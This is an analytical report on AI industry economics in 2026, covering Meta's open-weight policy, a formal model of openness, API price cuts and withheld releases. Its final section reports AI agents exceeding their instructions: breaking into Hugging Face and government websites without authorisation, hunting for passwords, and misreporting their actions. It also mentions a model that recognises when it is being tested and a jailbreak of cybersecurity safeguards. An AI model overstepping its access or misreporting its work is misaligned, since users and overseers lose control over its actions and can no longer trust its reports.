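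Zuckerberg gave safety as a reason in his July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, writing that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Both safety and profit are reasons to keep a company's best model closed, so it is not clear from that choice alone which mattered more.

The licence for Muse Spark Open is better evidence of Meta's motives. Any company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue must sign a separate agreement before it sells access to the model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Llama's licences required a separate agreement only from companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The new limit does little for safety, because an attacker can still download the weights, but it protects Meta's API from competition by cheaper hosts. Commercial motives must have shaped the terms on which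 Meta reopened its models, whatever part safety played in closing them.

By August 2026 Zuckerberg was presenting openness as a safety measure. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he argues that it would be dangerous for one person to have a superhuman ability to break into computers, but that if everyone had it, defenders would use it to secure their systems. He also proposes giving the government early versions of new models so that it can protect critical systems first. This somewhat weakens his argument, because it implies that defenders need a head start, and publishing weights gives attackers and defenders access at the same time.

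The letter's position on biological weapons has a similar problem. Zuckerberg writes that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge, but the company cannot recall weights people have already downloaded. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training to make it harder to misuse without outside safeguards, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model*. That training should stop casual misuse, but a determined user can undo it with further training.

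Meta also gave its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. This oversight matters more for open models than closed ones because the US government told developers in August that it would not run its voluntary safety tests on open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model, champions open-weight push* (2026).

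### A formal model of how open to be

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, treat openness as a business decision involving three companies. An incumbent developer sells access to a model, a deployer builds an application on it, and an entrant later offers a competing model. The game has two periods:

1. The incumbent chooses a high or low fee per use and decides how open to be. Openness includes weights, documentation, tools and licence terms.
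2. The deployer decides how much work to put into adapting the model. A lower fee and greater openness both make more work worthwhile, which improves the application and increases its use.
3. In the second period the entrant offers its model at the low fee, and the deployer either stays with the incumbent or switches.

Openness affects the incumbent in two ways. It increases use in the first period, but the published tools and knowledge also make the entrant's model easier to adopt. Experience works in the incumbent's favour, because a deployer that has learned one model's quirks can adapt its successor more cheaply. In the second period both developers charge the low fee and are fully open, so the deployer stays if

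k × Q₁ ≥ η₁

Here Q₁ is use in the first period, η₁ is the incumbent's openness in that period, and k is how much each unit of use lowers the later cost of adapting the incumbent's model.

The incumbent has three strategies worth considering. With Harvest, it charges the high fee, opens fully and accepts that the deployer will leave. With Defend, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness just enough to retain the deployer. With Dominate, it charges the low fee, which builds up so much experience that it can be fairly open and still keep the customer. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the deployer earns 5 per unit of use, the fee is 2.5 or 0.5, and openness can be at most 1.5. The paper's formulas then give these profits for the incumbent:

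| k | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **7.81** | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 |
| 0.21 | 7.81 | **8.05** | 7.46 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | **9.00** | 1.29 |

This is the main result: as experience becomes more valuable, the best level of openness can fall sharply and then rise again.

A law that requires full openness can therefore leave society worse off. At k = 0.25 the incumbent could no longer keep the deployer, so it would switch to Harvest and raise its fee from 0.5 to 2.5. First-period use would fall from 5.1 to 3.1, even though the model would be more open. Second-period use would rise from 12.9 to 14.1, because the entrant's model would be easier to adapt. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when society's early loss exceeds its later gain.

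The paper cites Meta's change of policy as a reason to study openness, but the basic version of its economic model fits Llama poorly. In that version the incumbent earns only from fees, and Meta charged none for direct access to Llama. The paper's case in which one company is both developer and deployer fits better, since Meta used Llama in its own apps. In that case the company chooses full openness, as Meta did with Llama.

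The model fits Meta better after July 2026, when Meta had fees to protect. Low prices and partial openness look like Dominate, and the $20 million limit helps Meta keep the control over price that the model assumes. But the model also assumes that competing AI models are about equally capable. Meta went from a weak AI model to a competitive one in a year, which could explain its new pricing and licensing without any change in the value of experience. Xu and colleagues warn that a company's prices and openness do not prove which strategy it is following.

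### What bond markets did

Björkegren looked for an effect on the whole economy. If investors come to expect either enormous wealth or human extinction, they have less reason to save, so long-term interest rates should rise. But an earlier study by Andrews and Farboodi found that US government bond yields fell around major AI releases, nearly all of which were closed models.

Björkegren extended the sample to 47 releases from late 2022 to August 2025, 23 of them open and 24 closed, and measured yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open one. Across all releases, the effect was roughly zero. Corporate bonds moved similarly. The size of the effect did not depend noticeably on how capable the model was or, among open models, on whether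 it was Chinese.

One possible explanation is that investors expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely. Another is that companies borrow more to build their own systems when they can download a model. The release dates may also have coincided with other news, and the windows overlap heavily. The 47 windows of 31 days total 1,457 days, but the period had only about 700 trading days, so the average day falls into about two windows. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later, so their effects are very hard to tell apart. Björkegren's regressions account for the overlap, but only by assuming that the effects of different releases add up.

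The study offers little evidence on whether Meta chose well. It counts Llama among the open releases but ends eight months before Muse Spark, and it uses government bond yields, which do not measure one company's profits. Meta's shares rose 6% after it announced Muse Spark. Investors may have welcomed the closed weights, but they had also just learned that Meta could build a competitive model again.

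### Other American open-weight developers

Several American companies took Meta's place as publishers of open models, and most of them make their money from something other than the weights. Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models and sells the chips that run them, so it gains from almost any increase in the use of AI. Amazon released a model called Ergo and rents out cloud servers that customers can run it on. OpenAI gives away gpt-oss under a permissive licence but keeps its flagship models closed, which limits the sales it loses to the free model.

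Two startups have less to rely on. Thinking Machines charges for Tinker, which lets customers train open-weight models further on their own data. Reflection raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open frontier models, and planned to earn money from large companies and from governments that want control over their AI. Its position is the riskiest of the five because it has to pay for frontier training without an established business.

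### Did the restart leave Meta behind?

Muse Spark's score of 52 in April cannot be compared with the scores of Meta's autumn models. Artificial Analysis has revised its index since then, and Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives the same model an estimated 31. The November scores are a better guide:

| Model at maximum effort | Score | Cost per task |
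|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | $0.15 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36 | $0.41 |
| Muse Ember | 36 | $0.14 |
| Muse Wonder | 44 | $6.95 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | $1.01 |

The figures for Meta's models come from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), and the cost for Luna comes from Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026).

Meta clearly trails the leading developers in capability. The standard version of Wonder scores 44. OpenAI's Sol, released five weeks later, scores 13 points higher at about a seventh of the cost, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 21 points higher than Wonder. Meta's strongest model, Wonder Full, may narrow the gap, but at launch it was available only to subscribers of Meta's coding tool.

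Meta leads among cheap models. Its Ember has the same list prices for input and output as Haiku and Luna, yet it matches Haiku at a third of the cost per task, so it must need fewer tokens or reuse more of them at the lower cached price. Ember's main weakness is factual knowledge. On Artificial Analysis' knowledge test, it answered 21.1% of questions correctly, compared with 34.7% for Haiku, and declined to answer 64%. This weakness matters less for the work Meta designed Ember to do, such as extracting data from documents the customer supplies.

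Meta wants customers to use the two models together, with Wonder planning a job and Ember doing most of the work, according to Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026). At the average costs above, a job with one Wonder task and 20 Ember tasks would cost $6.95 + $2.80 = $9.75. Using Sol instead of Wonder would reduce the total to $3.81, so a customer who likes Ember has a good reason to buy the planning from OpenAI.

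The year without a release only partly explains why Meta is behind. Muse Spark came within five points of the lead in April, and Meta ranked third among developers in early September, so the new group had largely caught up before rivals pulled ahead again in the autumn. Those rivals now have the advantage at the top of the range, and Zuckerberg called even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable" in his August letter.

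Meta may be able to accept that for longer than Anthropic or OpenAI could, because advertising funds it and its plan to offer a free agent to billions of people depends more on cost than on depth. At list prices, 100 million index-style tasks a day would cost about $5 billion a year with Ember and about $254 billion with Wonder. Most everyday requests are much smaller than these tasks, and Meta pays less than list price to run its own models. Even so, only a model as cheap as Ember could plausibly serve that many people for free.

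## The price cuts of June to November 2026

Meta's Muse Ember, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna all cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. OpenAI reached that price first, on 22 September 2026. In June, the previous version of Luna had cost $1 and $6. The strongest models became only 20% cheaper between June and November and still cost far more than the best models of January.

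### The changes in order

| Date | Model | Input | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 | Twice the price of Opus 4.8 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 | Same as GPT-5.5 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 | $15 | New |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 | $6 | New |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $25 | Same as Opus 4.8 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2 | $12 | −20% |
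| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | −80% |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol (promotion) | $4 | $20 | −20% and −33% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | New top model |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | −20% from Opus 5 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | −50% from GPT-5.6 Sol's promotion |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | −50% and −58% from GPT-5.6 Luna |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | −20% from Fable 5.1 |
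| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 | $20 | Same as Gemini 4 Argon's standard price |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | −20% from GPT-6 Astra |

Willison quotes the June prices for GPT-5.6 from OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) sets out the July cuts. Amazon's cloud service passed on both cuts the same day, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026). *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes the August promotion, which OpenAI promised to keep until at least 21 November.

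The table leaves out cached input, which is text the server has already stored. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, and a new price war* that cached input makes up more than 90% of the input in long agent conversations. In September Anthropic cut the price of cached input by 75% with Fable 5.1 and by 60% with Opus 5.5, so companies running agents saved more than the prices in the table suggest.

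### Why reports of the same cut disagree

The price per token fell 20% with Opus 5.5, but reports of the cut range from 20% to 60%. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic also promises that typical work will cost 40% less than with Opus 5. Mint's *OpenAI & Anthropic Launch Cheaper AI Models Days After Urging Caution* wrongly gives 40% as the price cut. Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance* makes the same mistake in its headline but gives the correct token prices below it. The 60% figure, in the headline of Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026), comes from comparing Opus 5.5 with the more expensive Fable 5.1.

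A job can become about 40% cheaper even if Opus 5.5 uses exactly as many tokens as Opus 5. Take an agent that reads 2 million cached tokens, adds 100,000 tokens to the cache and writes 20,000 tokens of output:

Opus 5: $1.00 + $0.625 + $0.50 = $2.125

Opus 5.5: $0.40 + $0.50 + $0.40 = $1.30

That is a saving of 39%. A job without cached input saves only 20% unless the model also uses fewer tokens.

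According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the 40% saving holds at the default effort setting, but at maximum effort the new model costs more than the old one. Willison twice asked Opus 5.5 at maximum effort to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Both times it used its entire limit of 128,000 output tokens on reasoning and drew nothing. Each attempt cost $2.56.

Measured from June, OpenAI's September price cut was larger than the 50% reported in headlines. GPT-6 Sol's output price is 50% below GPT-5.6 Sol's promotional price and 67% below that model's original price. Luna's output price fell 92% in two steps over 88 days.

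### What happened on 22 September

With Opus 5.5, Anthropic cut the price of Opus to exactly what OpenAI was charging for GPT-5.6 Sol. About an hour later, OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Sol, a better model, for half that price. *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5 With Lower Prices and Faster Output* (Levytam, 2026) was published at 17:25 UTC, and *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) followed at 18:22.

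OpenAI told Franzen that the new prices were permanent and that improvements in inference and caching had made them possible. That it was responding to Anthropic is an inference. OpenAI could have changed its prices within an hour, but it must have finished the models well before that. It also had other reasons to choose $2 and $10. That was half its promotional price, and it matched the price of Claude Sonnet 5, whose introductory discount Anthropic had made permanent in August. Grok 4.7 had come out the day before at $2 and $6. OpenAI could have settled on the price weeks earlier without knowing about Opus 5.5.

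The timing of the launch looks more deliberate than the price, since a lab with a finished model can choose its launch day. But both companies launched in the morning, California time, and when labs release something every few weeks, their launches will sometimes coincide by chance.

Sol cost less per token but was not the better buy for every job. Opus 5.5 went to the top of Artificial Analysis' index at launch. OpenAI advertised Sol as beating Claude Opus 5 on a test of office automation at a 91% lower cost per task, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026). But Anthropic had replaced Opus 5 an hour earlier, and OpenAI ran Opus 5 at maximum effort, where it tends to waste tokens.

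Luna's price also undercut most of the cheap Chinese models, though not all of them. Franzen's price list gives these costs for two jobs, one that mostly reads (10 million input tokens, 1 million output) and one that writes as much as it reads (1 million of each):

| Model | Mostly reading | Equal reading and writing |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (Meta's Contributor rate) | $1.20 | $0.30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $1.50 | $0.60 |
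| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Flash | $1.68 | $0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $2.10 | $0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, peak hours | $4.20 | $1.50 |
| MiniMax-M3 | $4.20 | $1.50 |

Luna costs less than Xiaomi's model only when a job has more than 5.5 input tokens for every output token. Xiaomi released its model one day before Luna, so OpenAI may have priced Luna to compete with DeepSeek and been undercut on output price before launch.

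On 22 September, Anthropic's cheapest current model, Haiku 4.5, cost ten times as much as Luna. Anthropic responded with Haiku 5.5, which by early November, less than seven weeks later, had the same list price as Luna.

### Did serving the models become cheaper?

OpenAI credits part of the July cuts to GPT-5.6 Sol itself. Under human direction, the model rewrote kernels, the small programs that carry out its arithmetic on a chip. Chips often sit idle while they wait for data from memory or for other chips to finish. According to the engineering post that Willison (2026) quotes, Sol looked for calculations that OpenAI could do in advance, skip or run in parallel. This work helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%, and further experiments raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%.

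If those savings are separate, the same request now costs OpenAI

0.80 × (1 / 1.15) ≈ 0.70

of what it did before, or 30% less. That easily covers Terra's 20% cut. It does not come close to covering Luna's 80%, and OpenAI left the price of Sol unchanged that day, although Sol was the model it described making cheaper to run. OpenAI mentions other improvements without putting numbers on them. One of them, helping agents avoid repeating work, lowers the number of tokens a job needs and so does nothing to explain a lower price for each token.

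Lower costs could more easily explain the September cut, because GPT-6 Luna is a new model and may be smaller or better designed. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, whose efficient design is public, sells for $0.15 and $0.60 outside peak hours. If Luna is about as efficient, it could break even at a similar price. This assumes DeepSeek isn't losing money at that price, which can't be confirmed from its price list.

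Lower costs probably explain more of Anthropic's cut than of OpenAI's. Anthropic wrote in its updated prospectus that customers wanted more computing power than it had, according to ANI's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). A company in that position has little reason to cut prices just to attract more work, but a lower price is an effective way to move customers from Fable to a model that needs fewer chips for the same job.

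### Did cheap rivals force the cuts?

The cuts were deepest where customers had the most alternatives. From June to September, OpenAI cut its output price by 92% for Luna and 67% for Sol. From September to November, it cut the output price of Astra, which had only one or two close competitors, by 20%.

Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that OpenAI made these cuts three weeks after GPT-5.6's general release, while price cuts often come months after a launch. It adds that cheap Chinese open-weight models had put OpenAI under pressure to justify its prices. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* similarly treats Opus 5 as a response to GPT-5.6 Sol and Chinese competitors.

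The pressure on Luna came from cheaper models such as GLM-5.2, whose output cost $4.40 against Luna's $6. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 two weeks before OpenAI cut Luna's price, but K3 is an unlikely cause because it already cost more than Luna. Its prices of $3 for input and $15 for output were about the same as Terra's.

Customers can now split one job between several models, which makes the price of the cheap one matter more. OpenAI itself suggests having Sol plan a programming job and Luna carry out the well-defined parts. Suppose a job takes a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens, and GPT-6 Sol does the hardest fifth of it:

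| Model for the other four fifths | Cost of the whole job |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $4.00 |
| Luna at its June price | $2.56 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $1.02 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.96 |

At Luna's June price, a customer would save 60% by sending the easy work to DeepSeek, but the September price removes any gain from using a second supplier. At that price, OpenAI earns $0.96 on a job that would bring in $4 if Sol did all of it. The price cut makes sense only if OpenAI expects customers to split their work anyway, and many were doing so in the summer. By July, the four largest American closed-model labs had only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic.

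Willison moved a demonstration of his software to GPT-6 Luna on the day the model came out. OpenAI went further in October with GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for invoices and data entry that costs half as much as two others in its range, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

### Is OpenAI selling below cost?

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying to serve customers. OpenAI's was 39% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 33%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. This estimate assumes that every GPT-5.6 model had this margin at its June price, so $100 of sales cost $61 to serve. It also assumes that serving costs then fell by the 30% calculated above, to about $42.

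After its 20% cut, Terra would bring in $80 for the same work and have a margin of 47%, higher than before. Luna would bring in $20 and lose $22. To break even after the cut, Luna must have cost less than $29 per $100 of sales in June, which means a gross margin of at least 71%. A margin that high is quite possible for a small model at $6 per million output tokens, especially if the 39% average includes the cost of free users. Either OpenAI had been charging well above cost for Luna, or it found savings it hasn't described, or it was selling Luna at a loss after the cut, and there isn't enough published data to tell which.

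Jin reports in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI cut its latest prices to gain market share. A company can do that and still cover its serving costs. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* explains that growth eventually pays for research if each customer brings in more than it costs to serve them, but brings bankruptcy closer if the company loses money on each one.

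OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 suggest that its prices covered the cost of serving customers. It took in $13.07 billion and spent $7.5 billion on serving them, according to Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. That is a gross margin of 43%, higher than the adjusted 33% reported elsewhere, so the two measures must count costs differently. Both margins are positive, but they are averages from before the price cuts, and a positive average can include a low-priced model that loses money.

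The results for the third quarter of 2026 include research as well as serving costs:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | −$10.9 billion | +$2.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |
| Margin in the previous quarter | −150% | 19% |

Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* warns that OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures are not directly comparable. When a cloud provider sells access to a model and keeps part of the money, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue and OpenAI counts only what it receives. Gulf News mentions two figures for OpenAI's annualized revenue, $50 billion and $70 billion. If the higher one counts partner sales in full, and the same ratio applied to the quarter, OpenAI's quarterly revenue would be $14 billion and its margin −78%. Its loss in dollars would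 be the same, and Anthropic's finances would still be much stronger.

OpenAI's revenue rose by about $3.3 billion from the second quarter to the third, while its costs rose by about $4.1 billion. Those costs include training and research, so the figures don't show that it sold tokens at a loss. Anthropic's margin fell too, mainly because it had to buy $5 billion of expensive short-term computing capacity.

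Lower costs are enough to explain the modest price cuts to Terra and Opus, but competition better explains how far and how fast Luna's price fell. OpenAI may be selling Luna below cost, though its enormous losses are weak evidence of that.

### The same ability gets cheaper while the best model gets dearer

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, counting the tokens each model used as well as their price. Since 2023 this cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter:

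(1 − 0.47)⁴ ≈ 0.08

After a year, the same score costs about a thirteenth as much. OpenAI similarly estimates that GPT-5.6 Luna does the work of a year-old frontier model for about 6% of the cost, or roughly a seventeenth.

How fast the cost falls depends on the task and on how new the ability is. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that it falls 39% to 43% a quarter for games and 50% to 52% for mathematics. On average, the cost drops 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches a score, but only 32% a quarter two years later. Over a full year, those rates would reduce the cost 75-fold and just under fivefold. This may be because the first lab to reach a level can charge extra until others catch up, but the study didn't test this.

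*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) compares the cost of scoring 75% on the science test GPQA Diamond, on a scale where guessing scores zero. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question at that level. GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004, about 725 times less. That sum buys only 67 output tokens at Luna's launch price and 333 at its July price, so the calculation probably uses the July price. If so, a single price cut accounts for a factor of five in that drop.

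Few customers save this much, because they would have to switch to the cheapest suitable model every time one came out. Developers may also tune models to the tests. Roodman and Bye describe a five-year trend, but Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the figures from before 2023 are extrapolated.

Prices for the best models have risen. OpenAI's top output price rose fivefold between GPT-5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, to $50, then fell to $40 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Machine Herald (2026) called the doubling from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 the largest increase in the GPT-5 series. Anthropic had cut its top price by two-thirds in late 2025, to $5 for input and $25 for output, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two-thirds*. It kept Opus at that price through four more versions but introduced a higher tier, Fable, at twice the price. In a year,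 the output price of the best model rose fourfold at OpenAI and 60% at Anthropic, though the cost of a task rose less.

Both trends arise because labs charge a high price for their newest ability, then soon sell nearly the same ability in a cheaper model. GPT-5.5 cost $30 for output in April, and nine weeks later OpenAI offered Terra as a competitive alternative at half the price. In July, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* promised performance close to Fable 5's at half the price. Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Fable 5.1 and matched it on most work at 40% of its token price.

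Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models are less of a threat to the leading labs because the labs' own models are becoming cheaper as well as smarter. That holds for the labs' market share but is less reassuring for their profits, since open models are probably one reason the labs had to cut prices.

### What low margins do to the race

Low margins have not left research short of money so far, because investors have paid for most of it. In 2025 OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and made about $5.6 billion in gross profit, and investors covered the difference. A price war therefore threatens research mainly by making investors less willing to keep funding it.

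OpenAI held more than $73 billion in cash and securities after the first quarter of 2026, when it used $3.7 billion. But The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that the company expected to use $25 billion in all of 2026 and $57 billion in 2027. At that rate, the money would run out near the end of 2027. In the same forecast, OpenAI assumes its gross margins will rise to between 52% and 67%, which will be hard if it has to keep cutting prices.

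Lower prices can pay for themselves if customers use enough additional tokens:

growth in use needed = old gross profit per token / new gross profit per token

If Luna's margin had been 39% both before and after its 80% price cut, customers would have to use five times as many tokens for OpenAI to earn the same gross profit. If the cut had reduced the margin from 39% to 10%, they would have to use almost 20 times as many.

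OpenAI's revenue growth rose from 18% in the second quarter to about 50% in the third, according to ANI's *OpenAI continues to report heavy losses as revenue rises*. Lower prices can explain only part of that increase. The July cuts applied for two of the three months and the September cuts for nine days, and GPT-6 Astra launched that quarter at a higher price than any earlier GPT-5 model except the Pro versions. The Wall Street Journal later put annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, so any growth in use after the September cuts had not yet raised that figure.

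A long price war favours companies with other income. Google is selling two of its Flash models at half price until the end of December, and Meta can pay for cheap tokens with advertising. OpenAI is building an advertising business, which it expects to improve its margins. About 100 million people now pay for ChatGPT, 8.5% of its weekly users. Anthropic has fewer other sources of income. By November it had committed to buy or lease about $895 billion of computing capacity, and it can't keep its prices low for long unless its costs fall too.

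The cheaper models showed no obvious loss of safety. OpenAI reported that Sol and Luna did better than their predecessors on its alignment tests, including those for misleading claims about coding work, and Opus 5.5 had the best result of any model on Anthropic's automated audit. But both companies were testing their own models, and Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 5.5 often seems to recognise when it is being tested, which makes its behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

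Lower token prices help both attackers and defenders. In September, an attacker could make about ten attempts at a cyberattack with Luna for the price of one in June. Monitoring also became cheaper. A million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra cost $40, and having GPT-6 Luna read all of them for signs of misconduct costs another 10 cents. A small model may miss what a stronger one is doing, but at that price a lab can hardly argue that monitoring is too expensive.

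## Releases and training runs that were held back in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI withheld finished models, and by the autumn they were delaying training runs as well. Anthropic held Mythos back from general release for about four months, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests, and Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. The companies chose these delays, but the US government caused two more in June, which provide little evidence of how much of a lead a lab will give up voluntarily.

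| Delayed step | Who decided | When | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release of Mythos | Anthropic | February to June | Use by selected organisations; sales of other Claude models |
| All use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department, by order | From 12 June | Claude Opus 4.8 and other models |
| General release of GPT-5.6 | US government, by request | 26 June to 9 July | A preview for selected partners |
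| Part of OpenAI's frontier training | OpenAI | Two weeks in the summer; larger runs until 28 August | Smaller runs under stricter controls |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Announced on 28 September | Sales of GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna |
| Pretraining of the next Claude | Anthropic | November to January | Sales of Fable 5.2; safety and security work |

The effect of a delay depends on when it happens. Keeping a model from customers limits misuse, but the lab's own staff can still use it to build the next one. To slow research, a lab has to wait before training a model or before letting its researchers use it.

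### Mythos, from February to June

Anthropic was concerned that Mythos could be used for cyberattacks, because a model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Anthropic gave selected organisations a version called Mythos Preview, which let defenders start on repairs before attackers could buy an equally good tool. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay Amodei published in June, compared the slowness of political institutions to that of a creature in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a whole day to say hello.

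The wait ended in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Fable 5 had safeguards to limit its use for certain cybersecurity tasks, including finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic presumably spent part of the four months building these safeguards.

In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay critical of the company. Epoch AI's scores make that plausible. At launch Fable 5 scored only about three points higher than GPT-5.5 and almost the same as GPT-5.5 Pro, so its lead was equal to at most three months of progress at the recent rate. A similar model released in February would have faced weaker competition, though Fable 5 may have been better than the version of Mythos that existed then.

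Lost revenue is harder to find. Anthropic's sales rose from roughly $4.8 billion in the first quarter to $11.5 billion in the second, even though Mythos was not on general sale for most of that quarter. Sales might have risen further with Mythos, but Anthropic was so short of chips that it had to ration Fable 5 in June, and it could hardly have served many more customers in February. Withholding the model also kept rivals from training on its outputs, so the four-month wait did Anthropic less harm than its length suggests.

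### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic had been selling Fable 5 for a few days when it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that the letter cited national security and demanded that Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees.

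Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to make sure it complied. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The legal basis was export controls, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. It had judged the model safe enough to sell, so any sales lost were due to the order rather than to Anthropic's own caution. By early September, Anthropic was selling Fable 5.1.

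Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to preview GPT-5.6 with a small group first. The delay was formally voluntary, but OpenAI had a strong reason to agree because its main rival had just lost two models overnight.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of the training for Astra. OpenAI says it also held back larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions until it had set higher safety and security standards, and restarted the main run on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI announced its pause only days after Anthropic had insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down.

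In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. It then announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy, but Jain described a trade-off between laziness and these problems. Suppose an agent repairing a program needs a server it lacks permission to open. A lazy agent gives up too early, while an overly persistent one looks for someone's password. Training that rewards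 finished work can push a model towards excessive persistence.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a harsher account from The Wall Street Journal, which reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose its actions. Overreach is worse when the model also misreports what it did, because the user then has no reason to look for the overreach.

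OpenAI's other launches continued despite the shelved model. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before, and a spokesperson said more models would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. At its developer conference on 29 September, OpenAI presented a new personal assistant and other products that act more independently.

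OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but instead released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so its new top model arrived 17 to 47 days later than planned. Its annualised revenue ended November about $12 billion below target. If the delay explained that entire gap, it would have cost OpenAI between $0.6 billion and $1.6 billion in revenue. The actual loss was probably much smaller, since OpenAI was also losing ground to Anthropic and nobody knows how well GPT-6.1 would have sold.

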